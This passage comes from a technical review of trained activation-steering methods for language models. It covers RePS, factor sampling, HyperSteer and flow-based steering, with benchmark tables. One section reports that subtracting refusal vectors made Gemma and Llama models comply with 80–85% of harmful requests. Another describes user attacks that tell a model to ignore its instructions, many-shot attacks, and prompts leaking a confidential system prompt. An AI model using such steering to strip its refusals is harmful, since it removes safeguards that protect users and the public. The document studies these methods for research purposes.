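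A large β has a different effect in SimPO, where it multiplies the terms for both responses. *RePO* (2025) shows that as β approaches infinity, SimPO's weighting becomes a threshold, so a pair counts fully or not at all depending on whether the preferred response is far enough ahead. In RePS, a large β⁺ moves the threshold beyond what the preferred response can reach.

These calculations use the formula for β⁺ as Wu and colleagues print it, with log-probabilities of whole responses and no division by length. If β⁺ used per-token averages, the loss would be quite different. In the example, the weight would be 2.5 − 0.8 = 1.7, the positive term would be 1.7 × (−2.0) + 1.5 = −1.9, and the loss would be 2.04. The update would have 87% of its full size, and it would fall to half once the casino paragraph reached −0.88 per token, a realistic target that corresponds to an average probability of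 about 41%. The ordinary response would also have a real influence on v, because its weight would be 1, compared with 1.7 for the casino paragraph.

*What Drives Representation Steering?*, a later paper, supports the view that the printed weight can get very large. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) trained vectors with only the positive term and added a scaling factor φ to β⁺. They tried φ = 0.02, which would cut the 220 in the example to at most 4.4, and φ = 0.00001, which makes β⁺ equal to 1 for any realistic pair. Their best vector used 0.02 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.00001 on Llama-3.2-3B, and both steered well. A large β⁺ is therefore not essential, at least for refusal, the behaviour they studied.

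If β⁺ really is in the hundreds, it is harder to explain why RePS steers better than language modelling. The difference in the size of the loss can't be the reason, because Wu and colleagues train with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so multiplying the whole loss by 200 barely changes the steps. The remaining possible explanations are the extra weight on improbable responses, the small pushes from the ordinary response and the negative term, and the training settings, which they tuned separately for each loss. They tried training without the negative term but rejected it after comparing scores on a development set of only three concepts. They also list the reason for RePS's advantage as an open question.

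### Factor sampling

At each training step, the code draws the factor α in the positive term at random from a fixed list, which for the two Gemma-2 models runs from 2 to 20 in steps of 2. Wu and colleagues call this factor sampling. Earlier work had varied the factor only at test time.

The reason they give is the length of the residual stream, ‖h‖, which they call the layer norm. It tends to grow during pretraining and differs between layers. A vector that is short compared with h has little effect, however good its direction, so a v trained at α = 1 has to grow until its length is comparable to that of the stream at its layer. Whether it reaches that length in a few hundred steps depends on the learning rate. Wu and colleagues found that their trained vectors had lengths of about 20 to 30. Multiplying these by factors between 2 and 20 gives lengths between 40 and 600, and they chose the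 list of factors so that these products roughly match the typical length of the stream. For the larger Gemma-3 models, the factors run from 20 to 200.

Because the stream changes by αv, the factor α also multiplies the gradient that reaches v from the stream. The vector has to introduce the concept at low factors and keep the text coherent at high ones. A vector trained on both should tolerate a wider range of strengths, although Wu and colleagues still choose the best factor for each concept at test time, from a list that extends to 50.

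The best evidence for factor sampling comes from Wu and colleagues' search for good training settings, in which scores varied far more from one setting to the next without it. Bao and colleagues compare published scores for vectors trained with the language-modelling objective. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a vector trained at a fixed factor of 1 scored 0.024, and one trained with factor sampling scored 0.788. At layer 10 of the 2B model, the scores were 0.072 and 0.663. These differences can't be attributed entirely to factor sampling, because the low scores come from the original AxBench experiments and the high ones from Wu and colleagues, who had also searched for better learning rates and training lengths.

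These figures also show that factor sampling does not depend on the preference loss. Wu and colleagues used it with their language-modelling baseline too, so their comparison of the two objectives is fair. Part of the improvement over ReFT-r1's 0.630 on the same layer of the 9B model therefore does not come from the preference loss.

### LoRA and LoReFT

The RePS loss requires only the probabilities of two responses under an intervention with adjustable strength, so it can also train LoRA and LoReFT with few changes. The formulas for both methods already include the strength factor α. The values of α used in training range from 0.2 to 2.0 because these methods learn their own scale and normally use α = 1.

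The negative term has to change for LoRA and LoReFT at rank 4, however, because they have no single direction to remove from the stream. The training code samples a negative factor instead, which subtracts the learned weight change in LoRA and pushes the stream's coordinates away from their learned target values in LoReFT. Both reintroduce BiPO's assumption that reversing the intervention should produce an ordinary answer.

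### What the trained vectors are like

Wu and colleagues found high cosine similarity between RePS vectors and vectors they had trained by language modelling on the same concepts. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and in a space with thousands of dimensions it is almost always close to 0 for two random directions. The logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it makes more probable, also gave similar results for both kinds of vector. These similarities are expected if β⁺ is large, because the two losses are then nearly the same.

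The vectors still differ in that those trained by language modelling were better for detecting whether a text contains the concept. If the negative term had a strong effect, the result would probably have been the opposite, since that term rewards a match with the model's own representation of the concept. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to language modelling finding directions tied to the meanings of individual words, which are useful for detection.

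They also offer some evidence from applying the vectors more strongly than in training. In one example, the models are steered towards positive feelings and enjoyable experiences and asked which herbs can be dried. At a factor of 40, twice the highest used in training, neither model mentions a herb. With the RePS vector, the model produces broken sentences about joyous gatherings and moments to savour, with whole phrases still intact. With the language-modelling vector, it produces mostly commas and small words such as "is" and "that", with an occasional "joyful" or "delightful". Wu and colleagues say the pattern holds across all their concepts, and they take it to mean that RePS vectors encode something about whole sequences, not just single words.

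The evidence does not fully support that reading. The judge's fluency ratings followed similar trends for both kinds of vector as the factor rose. The vectors can also have different lengths, so the same factor can push the model by different amounts, and the vector that breaks down sooner may just be longer. Comparing the vectors at equal values of ‖αv‖ would be more informative.

### Three ways to make a refusal vector

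Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point in the same direction, but it doesn't show whether they work through the same internal mechanism. Cheng and colleagues at the University of Maryland studied the mechanism for refusal, which a vector can induce on harmless requests when added and remove on harmful ones when subtracted. For each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, they made three vectors at a single layer, one by mean difference, one by language modelling and one with the positive half of RePS.

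All the vectors worked about equally well. Subtracting them got the models to comply with between 80% and 85% of 100 harmful requests, compared with at most 2% without steering. Adding them made the models refuse at least 97% of harmless requests. Training gained nothing over a simple average, whereas it helped a lot on AxBench, so trained vectors don't always outperform untrained ones. For refusal, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests is already effective without training.

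Cheng and colleagues traced the route by treating the model as a network of attention and feedforward blocks joined by connections. Gemma-2-2B has 8,790 of these connections from the steered layer onwards. For each one, they estimated how much of the vector's effect on the next token passes through it. They ranked the connections, kept the most important ones and ran the steered model with every other connection held at its unsteered value. About 10% of the connections preserved 85% of the effect, measured by how strongly the model favours the steered token over the unsteered one. For the mean-difference vector on Llama, the figure was 11%.

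The important connections were largely the same for all three methods. About 90% or more of a smaller set from one vector also appeared in a larger set from another. Connections chosen for the mean-difference vector preserved most of the effect of the preference-trained vector, and vice versa, while random sets twice the size preserved less than 10%. The vectors themselves had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, so quite different directions can act through nearly the same parts of the model.

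Part of this agreement may come from the training data. Cheng and colleagues generated the compliant answers to harmful requests by steering the model with the mean-difference vector, so the two trained vectors learned partly from text generated with the untrained one. This makes it less surprising that the vectors have the same effect through the same mechanism, though it doesn't explain why their directions differ so much.

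The low similarities are hard to reconcile with the high ones that Wu and colleagues report, since the similarity between the language-modelling vector and the preference vector is also at most 0.42. The size of β⁺ could explain some of the difference. Cheng and colleagues kept it small, which makes RePS a true preference loss, so there is less reason to expect its vectors to resemble those from language modelling. But they also trained the preference vectors for only one or two passes through the data and the others for eight or nine, and refusal is a very different target from a topic. Nobody has yet varied β⁺ alone and measured how the vector's direction changes.

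Training also went much better when Cheng and colleagues used only the first 64 tokens of each response, although the responses ran to 512. They attribute this to refusal showing up early in an answer, which fits the explanation suggested earlier for BiPO's success with harmful requests. For the same reason, their results may not apply to AxBench, where a topic has to recur throughout the answer.

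Another experiment tested attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. One part of attention selects which earlier tokens to read from, and another determines what to copy from them. With the mean-difference vector, holding the choice of tokens at its unsteered state weakened steering by only 8.83% on average over three models, the third being Qwen3-8B. Holding the copied content at its unsteered state weakened it by 64%. Refusal steering therefore works mainly by changing the content that attention copies, rather than which tokens it reads from. Cheng and colleagues did not repeat this test with the trained vectors, but the shared connections make a similar result likely.

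They tested all three kinds of vector for redundancy by setting entries to zero according to how much each contributed to the steering effect. The vectors kept most of their strength with about 85% of their entries set to zero on Gemma and about 96% on Llama. The remaining entries also overlapped across the vectors more than expected by chance. Much of the difference between a preference-trained refusal vector and an untrained one therefore seems to lie in entries that contribute little to steering.

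## What RePS scored against prompting, from 2B to 27B parameters

Wu and colleagues tested RePS on four instruction-tuned Google models: the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, which AxBench had already used, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. They trained steering vectors, LoRA and LoReFT on each model, both with RePS and with the language-modelling objective. On the Gemma 2 models, they also trained all three with BiPO.

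Every combination of intervention and loss got the same tuning budget of 72 trial runs on the Gemma-2 models and 168 on the Gemma-3 models. The trials varied the learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data, layer and amount of dropout (random zeroing during training). Because tuning took about 1,000 runs in all, Wu and colleagues limited the development set to three concepts. They trained RePS vectors for ten random concepts and kept the three whose scores best followed the average. Using RePS vectors to select the concepts may have slightly favoured RePS.

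The final scores come from a single random seed. When Wu and colleagues ran two of their setups three times each, the best steering scores differed by up to 0.05, so a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 means little. The random split of the test instructions also affects the score. When Bao and colleagues reran RePS at layer 20 of the 9B model, the score ranged from 0.831 to 0.906, with a mean of 0.877, depending on which five instructions they used to choose the steering factor.

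### The vector against prompting

The last column of the table takes ReFT-r1 as the baseline. Nobody ran ReFT-r1 on Gemma 3 in this comparison.

| Model and layer | Prompting | RePS vector | Language-modelling vector | ReFT-r1 | Share of the gap closed by RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.663 | 0.633 | above prompting |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.568 | 0.509 | 44% |
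| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.788 | 0.630 | 59% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 | 0.580 | 0.401 | 33% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | 1.230 | 1.219 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | 1.269 | 1.228 | – | – |

The RePS vector outperforms prompting in one setting, layer 10 of the smallest model. The formula would give a share of 189% there, mainly because prompting is only 0.065 ahead of ReFT-r1. On the *AxBench* leaderboard, RePS averages 0.720 across the four Gemma-2 settings, compared with 0.894 for prompting and 0.543 for ReFT-r1. RePS therefore closes about half of the gap on average, but that average includes the setting where it beats prompting.

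The two low shares, 44% and 33%, probably understate how well a RePS vector can steer these models. Wu and colleagues searched for good training settings at layers 7 to 10 of the 2B model and layers 16 to 24 of the 9B model, then reused them at the 2B's layer 20 and the 9B's layer 31. Someone who only wanted to steer the 9B model would not choose layer 31, so the 59% at its layer 20 is the most useful of the three figures.

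The Gemma-3 scores are much higher than the Gemma-2 scores for every method, but the two sets aren't comparable. For Gemma 3, Wu and colleagues used only 100 concepts, allowed answers of up to 768 tokens instead of 128, and changed the training data. Steering scores had differed a lot between concepts about mathematics, code and ordinary text. Wu and colleagues suspected this was because AxBench takes its training instructions for mathematics concepts from mathematics datasets but tests on general requests from AlpacaEval. For Gemma 3 they drew the training instructions for all concepts from the pool for ordinary text. Prompting has no training stage, so the mismatch can't hurt it, and the original data may have made the gap between steering and prompting on Gemma 2 look somewhat larger.

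The families can be compared by the vector's score as a fraction of prompting's, which is 83% at layer 20 of the 9B model, 83% on the 12B and 82% on the 27B. On this evidence, the relative gap stays about the same as models grow from 9B to 27B. The RePS vector is also less consistent than prompting. In the rerun by Bao and colleagues, the standard deviation across concepts was 0.357 for the vector and 0.226 for prompting, so the vector's score on any given concept is harder to predict.

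Wu and colleagues tried several ways to improve the vector, but the gains were negligible. They suspected that steering every token with the same strength made the answers less relevant or less fluent, so they added a small trained layer to set the strength for each token. They also tried stopping the steering after a fixed number of steps, adding noise to the direction, and using a language model to analyze the vector's failures and write new training examples.

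### How much the preference loss contributes

The language-modelling vectors had the same factor sampling and tuning as the RePS vectors, so the improvement over ReFT-r1 can be split into two parts. At layer 20 of the 9B model, the better training procedure raises the score from 0.630 to 0.788, and the preference loss raises it further to 0.892. RePS closes 59% of the gap, with about 36 percentage points coming from the procedure and 23 from the loss.

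The preference loss accounts for about three quarters of RePS's improvement over the methods of January 2025 at layer 10 of the 2B model, but only a fifth at layer 31 of the 9B model. It accounts for about 40% of the total improvement across all four settings, so most of that improvement would have been available without preference pairs.

On Gemma 3, the preference loss improves on the language-modelling loss by only 0.011 for the 12B model and 0.041 for the 27B. These gains close 4% and 13% of the gap between the language-modelling vector and prompting, compared with 36% at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Both gains are smaller than the 0.05 by which repeated runs could differ. But RePS is ahead in all six settings, which would be unlikely if the losses were equally good, so its advantage is probably real but small on Gemma 3.

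Wu and colleagues suggest that the longer search on Gemma 3 narrowed the differences between methods by improving all of them. Model size doesn't seem to explain the narrowing. Bao and colleagues trained both kinds of vector on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which is larger than either Gemma 3 model, and tested them on 100 concepts. The language-modelling vector scored 0.798, RePS 0.947 and prompting 1.060, so the preference loss closed 57% of the gap between the language-modelling vector and prompting.

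They acknowledge that their tuning of these two methods may not have been optimal, and the scores were very sensitive to it. With training factors up to 600 instead of 200, the language-modelling vector's score fell to about 0.41 and RePS's to about 0.56. The choice of factors changed both scores by nearly 0.4, far more than the choice of loss did. Both sets of results are consistent with the preference loss helping most when the rest of the training is imperfect. Checking this would require running both losses on one large model, with short and long searches.

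### LoRA and LoReFT

LoRA and LoReFT at rank 4 steer at least as well as a single vector only on the smallest model, even though they have many more trainable parameters.

| Intervention and loss | 2B, layer-10 concepts | 2B, layer-20 concepts | 9B, layer-20 concepts | 9B, layer-31 concepts | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, language modelling | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
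| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, language modelling | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.714 | – |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | – |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

Both methods act at the same four layers whichever list of concepts is used, so their scores hardly change between the two columns for each Gemma-2 model. LoReFT beats the vector at layer 31 of the 9B model because LoReFT can also act at earlier layers.

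On the 2B model, LoRA and LoReFT trained with RePS score between 0.06 and 0.10 higher than prompting. LoReFT manages this with plain language modelling as well, so matching prompting on a model of this size doesn't require a preference loss. On the 9B model neither method comes near prompting, and LoRA's score is actually lower than on the 2B. On Gemma 3, LoRA falls almost 0.3 short of the single vector, and RePS improves on language modelling by less than 0.01. LoReFT does worse still on the 12B model, and RePS makes it worse, not better. (For LoReFT on the 27B model, the main results table in the paper has very low scores, but an appendix states that Wu and colleagues excluded this combination because it would have needed too many tuning runs. Those scores are best ignored.)

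The decline looks more like a training problem than a limit on what LoRA can do. Wu and colleagues say that a more exhaustive search might raise the scores of both methods. On the 27B model, their best learning rate for LoRA with RePS was 0.001, the lowest they tried, so a lower one might have worked better. For Gemma-2-2B, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) later reported a score of 0.914 with a rank-8 LoRA on 500 AxBench concepts, compared with the 0.798 that Wu and colleagues got at rank 4. Its tuning used 499 concepts at a time instead of three. No comparable result shows LoRA catching up with prompting on a 27B model.

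### The comparison with BiPO

BiPO scored poorly. Its vectors scored 0.199 and 0.173 on the 2B model and 0.217 and 0.179 on the 9B, no better overall than the mean difference. LoRA with BiPO scored between 0.149 and 0.209, and LoReFT with BiPO stayed below 0.09. Wu and colleagues dropped BiPO for the larger models. They take the result as support for their view that a loss should not keep the steered model close to the unsteered one.

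The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the losses were trained and tested with different settings. Wu and colleagues trained BiPO at a fixed steering factor of 1 but sampled the factor for RePS and language modelling. At test time, they searched factors up to 10 for BiPO and up to 50 for the other vectors. They chose BiPO's factors separately to try to maximise its performance, and a fixed strength is closer to Cao and colleagues' original method.

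Language-modelling vectors trained at a fixed factor of 1 scored below 0.1 in the original *AxBench* experiments, even lower than BiPO's scores. BiPO's last place could therefore come from the factor rather than the reference model. Because the tuning differed, the comparison doesn't prove that BiPO is the better loss at that factor.

Steering strength alone can produce a gap this large. In *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a direction by a different method. At layer 20 of the 9B model, it scored 0.238 with a factor of 1 and 0.992 with a tuned factor. A good direction can therefore score around 0.2 when it is applied too weakly. The comparison with BiPO is imperfect because BiPO's factor was tuned at test time, but the search stopped at 10, and a short vector might have needed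 a larger factor.

The experiment shows only that BiPO, roughly as published, is a poor way to insert topics into answers. Testing whether the reference model causes this would require running BiPO with sampled factors, and Wu and colleagues don't report such a run.

### Suppressing a concept

The same vectors can also keep a concept out of the answer if the steering factor is negative. To test this, Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the AlpacaEval requests so that they called for the concept. They then replaced the concept rating with 2 minus that rating and took its harmonic mean with the instruction-following and fluency ratings, as before, so an answer full of apple trees now scores 0. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction to avoid the concept, which went before the request.

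| Suppression score | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.397 | 1.396 | 1.447 | 1.431 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Language-modelling vector | 1.211 | 0.936 | 1.154 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| RePS vector | 1.205 | 0.929 | 1.100 | 0.834 | 1.035 | 1.031 |

Prompting outscores RePS in every comparison, by 0.19 to 0.60. There is no score for a model with neither a prompt nor a vector, so we can't calculate what share of the gap the vectors close.

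The RePS loss includes a term meant for this case, which the language modelling loss lacks. Yet the RePS vector is slightly worse than the language modelling vector in all four Gemma 2 settings. On Gemma 3 it is better, by 0.12 and 0.09. The mixed result may come from the negative factors used in the test. RePS never uses them in training, and they can push the residual stream well past the point where the vector's direction has been removed. Testing the vectors with the removal step from training would show whether the term works.

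### Suppression when the user pushes back

In the Stanford blog post, written two months after the RePS paper, Wu concedes that trained vectors, LoRA and LoReFT still lag behind prompting on AxBench. Wu's main argument for these methods in the post is that a user can't talk the model out of the suppression they produce.

For this experiment Wu and colleagues replaced the topics with 20 rules about form, such as writing only in capital letters, answering only in Spanish or using emojis. Simple programs can check most of these, so the concept rating no longer depends on a judge model. The model had to avoid the given form. In the attacks, the user demanded that form and told the model to ignore instructions against it. The table compares scores on the same rules with and without the attack, using the better of the two layers for each Gemma-2 model.

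| Suppression score on 20 rules | 2B | 9B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt before the request, no attack | 0.843 | 0.924 | 0.769 | 0.774 |
| Prompt before the request, attack | 0.774 | 0.561 | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Language-modelling vector, no attack | 1.083 | 1.198 | 1.041 | 0.969 |
| Language-modelling vector, attack | 0.750 | 0.873 | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| RePS vector, no attack | 1.039 | 1.124 | 1.104 | 0.960 |
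| RePS vector, attack | 0.808 | 0.952 | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The attack cuts the prompt's score by 8% on the 2B model, 39% on the 9B, 44% on the 12B and 64% on the 27B. Wu and colleagues attribute this to better instruction following, because a model that obeys its instructions more reliably also obeys a user who tells it to drop them. The RePS vector loses between 15% and 24%, with no clear trend by size. RePS also does better than language modelling under attack on all four models, including Gemma 2, where it had no advantage in ordinary suppression.

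Several details weaken this result. The vectors were already ahead of this prompt before any attack, so only part of their lead comes from resistance. Their factors were also chosen on the same 20 rules, whereas nobody tuned the prompts. The lead also depends on the layer. Under attack, the RePS vector scored below the prompt at layer 20 of the 2B model (0.557) and layer 31 of the 9B model (0.518). Even at the better layer of the 2B model, the attack lowered the vector's score more than the prompt's. The strong evidence for vectors comes from the three larger models.

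When there was no attack, moving the instruction after the user's request raised the prompt's score. On the 9B model it reached 1.220, slightly above both vectors. Under attack, the same change lowered the score, to 0.171 on the 12B model and 0.135 on the 27B, perhaps because the attack text included an instruction to disregard whatever followed.

A second kind of attack fills the prompt with up to 200 example exchanges that break the rule, so that the model picks up the pattern. On Gemma-3-12B, the vector resisted this attack much better than an instruction placed before the examples, and the difference grew with the number of examples. An instruction placed after the examples worked about as well as the vector, but models under this attack often repeated the instruction in their answers, which would reveal a confidential system prompt.

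The vectors were good at suppressing rules about answering in a particular language, emojis and exclamation marks, but poor at suppressing rules about the passive voice, the past tense and double line breaks between paragraphs. Wu and colleagues suggest that training gives a clearer signal for forms the model rarely uses unprompted. In one example, a user writing in capitals asks Gemma-3-12B for instructions on wrapping a present, written only in capitals. The steered model introduces its guide as "using all capital letters" but writes it in ordinary type.

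Steering can also resist users when it inserts a concept instead of suppressing one. Bao and colleagues tested this by steering the model towards a concept while the user's request told it to leave the concept out. Averaged over 50 concepts on Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 0.080, a language-modelling vector 0.791 and a vector trained with the preference loss 0.847. Each vector's strength was learned during training, and much of the resistance depended on it. At half strength, the preference-trained vector scored only 0.171. A vector strong enough to override an attacker will also override a user who has a good reason for not wanting the concept.

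## Generating the steering vector from a written description

The trained interventions described so far need new sample responses and another training run for each concept, whereas a prompt needs only a sentence. To avoid this, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained one network in *HyperSteer* to turn a written description into a steering vector. A network that outputs the parameters of another network is called a hypernetwork. If the hypernetwork learns the general relation between descriptions and vectors, it should also produce a working vector for a concept that was not in its training data.

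### How HyperSteer works

The hypernetwork starts out as a copy of the model it will steer, in most cases with some of the later layers removed. It processes the description s, for instance "references to Java interfaces and their implementations", as ordinary text. A small feedforward network then converts the residual stream at the description's last token into a vector Δ, and the base model runs with

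h + Δ(s, x)

in place of h at layer 20. Here x is the user's request, which two of the three versions of HyperSteer also take as input.

Sun and colleagues train HyperSteer with the language-modelling objective, but gradient descent adjusts the hypernetwork's weights instead of the vector. All concepts share these weights, so training on legal terminology can also improve the vector for employment contracts.

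The training data come from AxBench and cover about 16,000 concepts. Each concept has the usual 72 instructions with responses by GPT-4o-mini, which makes about 1.15 million examples. Gemma-2-2B assigns low probability to many of these responses, so Sun and colleagues also tried training on responses generated by Gemma, but the steering scores were lower. Sun and colleagues suspect that Gemma's responses were worse, or that the judge, which is also GPT-4o-mini, gives higher scores to prose like its own.

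The simplest version of HyperSteer takes only the description as input. It produces one vector per concept and uses that vector for every request, as all the earlier steering methods do.

A second version takes the description followed by the user's request as input, so its vector for legal terminology can differ between a question about tenancy and one about boiling eggs.

The best version uses cross-attention, which lets a token collect information from a different network. The base model first processes the request up to layer 20, where the vector will go. At every layer of the hypernetwork, the description's tokens then select and copy information from the base model's residual stream at that layer, which gives the hypernetwork access to the base model's own representation of the request. This version has 22 layers for the 2B model and 34 for the 9B, and about as many parameters as the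 model it steers.

### Whether HyperSteer matches prompting

Sun and colleagues tested HyperSteer on 500 held-in concepts, using requests that were not in the training data, and on 500 held-out concepts. Prompting involves no training, so its two columns differ only in which concepts were tested.

| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
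| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and request | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

On held-in concepts, HyperSteer performs about as well as prompting, which matches the "on par" in the paper's abstract, although the results section describes it as slightly behind. The cross-attention version scores 0.011 higher than prompting on the 2B model and 0.016 higher on the 9B. Both differences are smaller than the 0.02 by which a rerun of prompting on the 9B model differed from the original. HyperSteer closes 105% of the gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting on the 2B model and 104% on the 9B, where RePS had closed 59% on the same layer. HyperSteer is trained with plain language modelling and no preference pairs, so the training loss cannot have been the main obstacle to matching prompting.

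But anyone who has 72 responses for a concept can train a vector for it directly. The reason to build a hypernetwork is to handle new descriptions, where "on par" overstates HyperSteer's performance. On held-out concepts, HyperSteer trails prompting by 0.154 on the 2B model and 0.157 on the 9B, or 20% and 14% of the prompting score. These differences are about three times as large as the variation Wu and colleagues saw between repeated training runs. ReFT-r1 has no held-out score because it has to train on each concept. If we use its held-in score as a rough baseline, HyperSteer closes 39% of the held-out gap to prompting on the 2B model and 66% on the 9B.

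The held-out scores are still strong compared with those of other steering vectors. HyperSteer scores 0.608 on the 2B model and 0.934 on the 9B model for concepts that were not in its training data. RePS scored 0.606 and 0.892 at layer 20 of the same models, using vectors trained on the test concepts. The 2B comparison somewhat favors HyperSteer, because Wu and colleagues had tuned RePS for earlier layers of that model. Even the description-only version scores 0.633 on the 9B model, about the same as the 0.630 that ReFT-r1 reached by training on each concept.

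HyperSteer's scores also depend on the steering factor, which AxBench tunes for each concept. A new concept therefore needs no training, but reaching the reported score requires some trial answers to tune the factor.

### Why the user's request matters

The description-only version scores 0.373 and 0.633 on held-out concepts, compared with 0.608 and 0.934 for cross-attention. A plausible reason is that a fixed vector has to work for every request. A vector strong enough to bring legal terminology into an answer about boiling eggs will be too strong for an answer about tenancy law, which needs almost no push. When the vector depends on the request, the network can adjust its direction and length.

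Part of the difference may come from how the description-only version is trained. Its loss includes ReFT-r1's extra term for detecting the concept, and its vectors all have length 1, so their strength has to come from a separate measurement of how active the concept is in text. The two versions that take the request as input have neither complication, so comparing them is cleaner. Reading the base model's activations instead of the words of the request raises the held-out score from 0.480 to 0.608 on the 2B model and from 0.760 to 0.934 on the 9B.

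Access to the request improves steering in general, but it does not seem to help more with unfamiliar concepts than with familiar ones. On the 2B model, the score drops by 0.134 from held-in to held-out concepts with cross-attention and by 0.139 with the description alone. On the 9B model, the drop is larger with cross-attention (0.157 against 0.118).

Sun and colleagues generated 250 vectors for each of ten held-out concepts to see how much the vectors change from one request to the next. With cross-attention, vectors for the same concept stayed closely aligned across requests, which suggests that the request modifies a vector whose main direction comes from the concept. Vectors for different concepts also resembled each other more than they did in the description-only version. Sun and colleagues attribute this to similar wording in the prompts, but it could also reflect something that all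 the training responses share, such as GPT-4o-mini's style or the habit of working an unrelated topic into an answer.

In the cross-attention, nearly all tokens of the description attended to the same one or few tokens of the request at every layer that Sun and colleagues examined. The hypernetwork may need only a summary of the request, which the base model has gathered at a few positions by layer 20.

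### Number of concepts, depth and starting weights

Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on sets of 10 to 16,000 concepts and scored it on held-out concepts. Each doubling of the number of training concepts raised the score by about the same amount, and cross-attention scored highest at every size. If the trend continues, more concepts would eventually close the remaining gap to prompting, but each equal gain would take twice as many additional concepts as the last. The training compute per concept falls as concepts are added. Sun and colleagues also see the quality of AxBench's concept labels as a limit.

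They varied the design in a smaller experiment on the 2B model, with one pass through the data and a test on ten concepts.

| Version | Held-in | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, 20 layers, pretrained start | 0.733 | 0.623 |
| Cross-attention, random start | 0.601 | 0.582 |
| Cross-attention, 8 layers | 0.721 | 0.610 |
| Cross-attention, 4 layers | 0.713 | 0.597 |
| Cross-attention, 2 layers | 0.707 | 0.549 |
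| Description only, language modelling | 0.517 | 0.340 |
| Description only, reconstruction | 0.511 | 0.375 |

Ten concepts are very few. Scores for individual concepts vary so much that differences of 0.02 or 0.03 in this table mean little.

Starting from the base model's weights raises the held-in score by 0.132 but the held-out score by only 0.041. This is surprising because a pretrained network already encodes the meaning of phrases like "legal terminology", which ought to help most with descriptions it hasn't trained on. Perhaps pretraining mainly speeds up learning, which matters a lot when the network trains on the data only once.

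Increasing HyperSteer's depth from 2 to 20 layers adds 0.026 to its score on held-in concepts and 0.074 on held-out ones. A shallow network learns the vectors for familiar descriptions nearly as well as a deep one but is worse at generating them for new descriptions. The two-layer version still keeps 88% of the held-out score, so most of HyperSteer's parameters contribute rather little.

The last two rows compare two ways of training the description-only version. In the reconstruction version, the network learns to reproduce the vector Δ* that ReFT-r1 had found for each concept, by reducing

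1 − cos(Δ, Δ*) + ‖Δ − Δ*‖²

The cosine term compares the directions of the two vectors, and the other term also compares their lengths. Reconstruction does slightly better on held-out concepts and slightly worse on held-in ones, and Sun and colleagues call the two losses roughly comparable. They chose language modelling, which has the practical advantage of not requiring thousands of trained ReFT-r1 vectors. Both held-in scores are close to ReFT-r1's own 0.509. This is natural for a network trained to copy ReFT-r1, but the network trained with language modelling scored about the same without that constraint. A fixed vector can do somewhat better at this layer, where RePS reaches 0.606, but not nearly as well as one that adapts to the request.

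### Steering along a flow

HyperSteer computes its vector once, after processing the request, and adds the same vector to every token of the answer. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces flow-based activation steering (FLAS), in which a network instead computes a separate change for each token and applies it in several small steps.

The method rests on the idea of a velocity field. A wind map is a familiar example, because it gives a direction and a speed for every place. A balloon released at one point drifts with the local wind, reaches a place where the wind is different, and drifts on from there. Its path can curve even though the wind at each point is a simple arrow. In FLAS, the balloon is the residual stream h of one token, and the map has thousands of dimensions instead of two. A trained network v gives the velocity at the current position h and time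 t for a concept with description c:

dh/dt = v(h, t, c)

The steered activation is the point that h has reached after a flow time T:

h′ = h + ∫₀ᵀ v(h(t), t, c) dt

No formula exists for this integral when v is a neural network, so the code approximates it with Euler's method. It divides T into N equal steps and treats the velocity as constant during each one:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

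Suppose the stream has only two entries and starts at (0, 0), with T = 2 and N = 2. The network first outputs the velocity (1, 0), so the first step leads to (1, 0). There it outputs (0.2, 1.5), so the second step leads to (1.2, 1.5). A single step of length 2 along the initial velocity would have ended at (2, 0) instead.

An ordinary steering vector is the special case in which the velocity v is the same everywhere and at all times. The path is then a straight line, so h′ = h + Tv, and the flow time T acts as the steering factor α. When the velocity varies, T still controls the strength, because a longer flow carries the activation further.

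### How the velocity field learns

Velocity fields of this kind come from generative modelling, where programs turn random noise into images. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, 2022) introduced a simple way to train them. Each training example uses a chosen path from a noise sample to a real image. The path determines the correct velocity at each point along it, and the network learns to predict that velocity.

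Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, apply this recipe directly to activations. They take a real activation a₁ from text that matches a description, draw random noise a₀ of the same size, and mix the two:

aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + ta₁

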